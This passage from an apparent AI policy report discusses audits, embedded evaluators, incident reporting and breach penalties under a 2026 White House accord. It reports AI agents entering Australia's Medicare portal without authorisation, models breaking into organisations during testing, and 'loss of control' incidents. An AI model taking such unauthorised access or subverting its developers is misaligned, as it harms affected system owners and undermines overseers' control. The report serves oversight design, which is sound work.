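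Developers might also try one institute after another until their model passed. Preregistration would help prevent this too, as long as a failure at one institute counted at all of them until the developer fixed the problem. The shared protocols of NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, are a start, and the Paris text gives the network a role in making results comparable. China has not signed the text, and its institutes would have to use similar tests before recognition could extend to Chinese models.

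Chip controls don't depend on a foreign developer's consent. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield argues that frontier AI's reliance on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure helps governance. He assumes that computing power will keep driving progress. If controls left a developer with a quarter of its rival's chips, a training run that took the rival three months would take the developer a year. But a method that needed only a quarter of the compute would bring that back down to three months.

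The controls also affect harmless and dangerous models alike, since a chip can train either. If they made open-weight models lag by eight months instead of four, a six-month hold would end before an open model caught up. But they would also strengthen the Chinese suspicion that the hold exists to protect an American lead. The United States could instead offer more chips to foreign developers that accepted the common test. That would give Chinese companies a reason to take part, but one of them could use the chips to catch up and then leave the agreement.

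## Auditing compliance, handling breaches and revising the threshold

A developer could break a shared threshold without anyone outside the company noticing. It might test one version of a model and release a stronger one, or leave a failed run out of its report. To catch this, an inspector needs good records and enough access to check them. Someone must then receive the findings, and someone must be able to order a halt. The White House accord of September 2026 is the main American attempt at such checks, and it is weakest on who can order a halt.

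### The four commitments in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to "four layers of controls and audits". The table combines the accord's text with the dates that the companies and the administration set on 3 December (CNA, 2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text.

| Commitment | What each company is to do | Date |
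|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
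| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of these commitments sets a release threshold. The companies have to watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but they don't have to hold a model back, however dangerous its abilities are. A company could therefore pass an audit of all its controls just before releasing a model far better at cyberattacks than any earlier one.

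The schedule is also awkward, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, and its board committee could meet to review compliance on the day they are due. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single test method. If the companies wrote a capability level and a required response into the January standards, the auditors would have a threshold to check.

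### From records to a halt

To check compliance with a threshold, an auditor would need the name of whoever approved the release and a log of every test and its settings, including failed and abandoned runs. The developer should also record a cryptographic hash of each model version, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. The auditor can then confirm that the developer released the model it tested.

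The auditor should choose which records to examine, because a developer that chose them could leave out every violation. Suppose a developer ran 400 tests and training jobs in a year and switched off required monitoring in eight of them. An auditor who examined 40 at random would have about a 57% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and one who examined 150 would have about a 98% chance.

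Under the accord, the findings go to the board committee. Companies don't have to publish them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but the accord does not expressly empower it to stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee already has that power. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace directors who tried to stop a release against his wishes.

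Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wanted measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix problems and clear responsibilities. A shared threshold could meet the last two demands by making a halt automatic. If the auditor reported that a model had failed, the developer would have to stop until a named official outside the company lifted the halt in writing. Managers could then not delay a halt by putting off the decision.

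### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the accord

The accord has no penalties, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute's suggestion that the FTC could punish broken promises rests on the commission's power to act against companies that deceive consumers. Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't*, a legal commentary, made the same argument about the voluntary commitments AI companies announced at the White House in 2023. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It considers implied claims as well as express ones, so vague wording doesn't fully protect a company.

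The accord's wording would still make a case difficult. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Nobody can prove such a statement false. But the signatories also declare that the companies "are committed to doing this", and the December deadlines are easy to check. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that had hired no auditor by January than against one that had hired a lenient auditor.

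Even a successful case might come too late. In a first deception case, the FTC usually obtains an order covering the company's future conduct and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks it. By then the developer might have released several more models.

It is also unclear how much the administration wants the FTC to enforce the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is a vice chair of the White House task force on AI. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

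According to the Cato Institute, the accord leaves unclear when and how the government may intervene and whether the arrangement will last. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed why clear rules for intervention matter. A company that expects the accord to lapse under the next president has little reason to build expensive controls.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside a company, can find problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also review the company's procedures, for example by checking whether its monitors cover every internal use of a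 model.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR may publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

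Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but the terms OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and check four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

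METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In many cases, OpenAI approves who is on the assessors' teams and chooses which employees the assessors may interview. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

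Mowshowitz was right to welcome the programme and the choice of evaluators, and right to conclude that it did not meet Altman's pledge. The assessors may find serious problems, but they would struggle to check whether OpenAI had followed its rules throughout the company if they can see only selected records and speak only to selected people.

Evaluators also need time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had only six days on site at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

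The yearly audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 will be harder to avoid, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement after an embarrassing report but can't opt out of a legal duty. However, a yearly audit may come many months after a breach that an embedded evaluator could have noticed within days. A coalition would benefit from having embedded evaluators watch for breaches and a yearly auditor check whether the company had responded to their findings. Neither could stop a release unless the coalition's rules or a law gave them that power.

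### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in the answer, but the accord does leave these questions open. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might accept a scope too narrow to cover the largest risks.

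A coalition could start from the rule in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but independence can still be hard to judge. One of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but a coalition shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

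An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

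AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the auditors it assigns. A developer could object to an auditor, for instance over a security risk, but the body would decide. It would also have to approve any dismissal. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because very few organisations can audit a frontier developer. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. For the next few years, the body might have to choose auditors by expertise and have a second organisation recheck a sample of their work.

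### How well companies have kept earlier promises

The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish safety frameworks. Ten months later, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, although 20 companies had signed by then. The 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored those twelve frameworks from 8% to 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores measure the quality of the written policies, so a company could score badly and still follow its policy fully.

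*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, comes closer to measuring compliance. It scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security could have scored zero, because the researchers could give credit only for what it had disclosed. But outsiders have no better way to judge a voluntary promise, which is the main reason to let auditors see confidential records.

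Vague promises make compliance hard to judge even when the facts are public. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by not publishing safety test results when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published information weeks later and said it had kept its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing results, so both sides could defend their reading.

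A dispute over OpenAI's framework in February 2026 had a similar cause. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Because an auditor can't settle such a dispute by inspecting more records, someone independent has to interpret the rule and publish the interpretation so that the next developer knows what it means.

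### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and then waited at least ten days, until 10 September, to tell the Australian government.

A reporting deadline affects only the second part. From 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Under that rule, OpenAI would have been at least a week late even if it had learned of the access on 31 August. Under California's 15-day rule, its report would have been on time only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

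Those rules might not have covered the incident. California's law requires a report when, for example, a loss of control causes death or injury, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to a government website may meet neither condition. Reports also go to California's emergency office, which has no duty to warn the Australian government. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report on California's law expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

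A shared rule could have closed these gaps with four requirements:

- Developers report any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system, whether or not anyone can yet show harm.
- They review the logs of agents that can reach the internet within seven days of each run.
- They send a short first report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and a full one later.
- They notify the owner of the affected system and its government, as well as their own regulator and auditor.

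Even if the agents had entered the portal on 30 June, OpenAI would have had to find the access by 7 July and report it by 10 July, two months earlier than it did. PYMNTS reported that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during testing never noticed, so developers can't rely on victims to alert them.

Prompt reports would also help auditors see patterns. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The court has not yet tested that claim. One unauthorised login may look like an isolated mistake, but dozens would be a strong reason to check whether the company's safeguards still justified its releases.

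### Responses to a breach

A coalition should decide on its responses before a breach occurs, and match them to the seriousness of the breach. One possible scale, from mildest to most severe, is:

| Breach | Response | If the weights are already public |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete report | Correct and publish the record | Still works |
| Missing runs or weak evidence | Repeat the test under an outside evaluator | Reveals the danger but can't reduce it |
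| Safeguards weaker than promised | Strengthen filters and monitoring by a deadline | Fails, because users can remove safeguards |
| Serious misuse or an unexplained incident | Limit access to vetted users | Fails |
| Release of a model that failed its test | Suspend the service and forfeit a deposit | Suspension fails, but losing the deposit still deters others |
| Repeated or concealed breaches | Withdraw the model and halt the developer's next one | Can't recall existing copies, but can still halt the next model |

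The coalition has to do most of its checking of open-weight models before release. An auditor should confirm that the model has passed before the developer uploads it. For a hosted model, some checks can continue after release.

A developer should face a much higher penalty for a breach it conceals than for one it reports. Suppose a reported breach costs a developer $50 million and a concealed one costs $500 million if anyone discovers it. A developer that considered only money would still hide the breach if it thought the chance of discovery was below 10%. Better auditing and whistleblower protection both raise that chance.

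Each response also needs an end condition, which the Fable 5 suspension lacked. For example, a coalition could require a developer to fix a faulty filter and pass the same test twice, with the auditor deciding within ten days. Without one, a careful developer might face an open-ended suspension, while a well-connected one might negotiate an early return.

### Revising the threshold

Tests go out of date, models find new routes to old dangers, and experts learn that some of their assumptions were wrong. A coalition could review its tests every quarter and its levels of acceptable risk once a year. It would also need to hold an early review after certain events:

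- a serious incident involving a model that had passed;
- a new method that brings out much more ability from existing models;
- a leak of the test questions;
- an open-weight model that reaches the threshold.

It should be easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen one, because a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. An independent technical panel could tighten a test immediately for a limited period. Loosening a test would require the regulator's approval, published reasons and 60 days' notice, and the change would not apply to any model that had already failed. Under California's 30-day rule, by contrast, a company could weaken a promise, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

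A developer may still have good grounds for asking to loosen a limit. The coalition can tell a correction from a retreat by checking whether the accepted risk has changed. The earlier risk budget assumed 20 groups of attackers a year and safeguards that stopped 90% of them, and it let a model multiply the remaining groups' chance of success by up to 6. If better intelligence shows that there are only ten groups, raising the limit to 11 is a correction, because the added yearly risk stays at 0.1 percentage points. If there are still 20 groups and the coalition raises the limit to 11 because a competitor has released a stronger model, the added risk doubles to 0.2 points, and the change is a retreat even if the members have good reasons for it.

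By this test, Anthropic was largely retreating when it replaced its pause pledge in February, because its main reason was competition rather than new evidence that the danger was smaller. The change it made in May, when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons, is harder to classify. The new version is more precise, but it came after a model had literally crossed the old one. An outside panel could have applied both versions to the same past models and published the results. If the new wording let through models that experts still considered dangerous, the panel could have rejected it before the next release.
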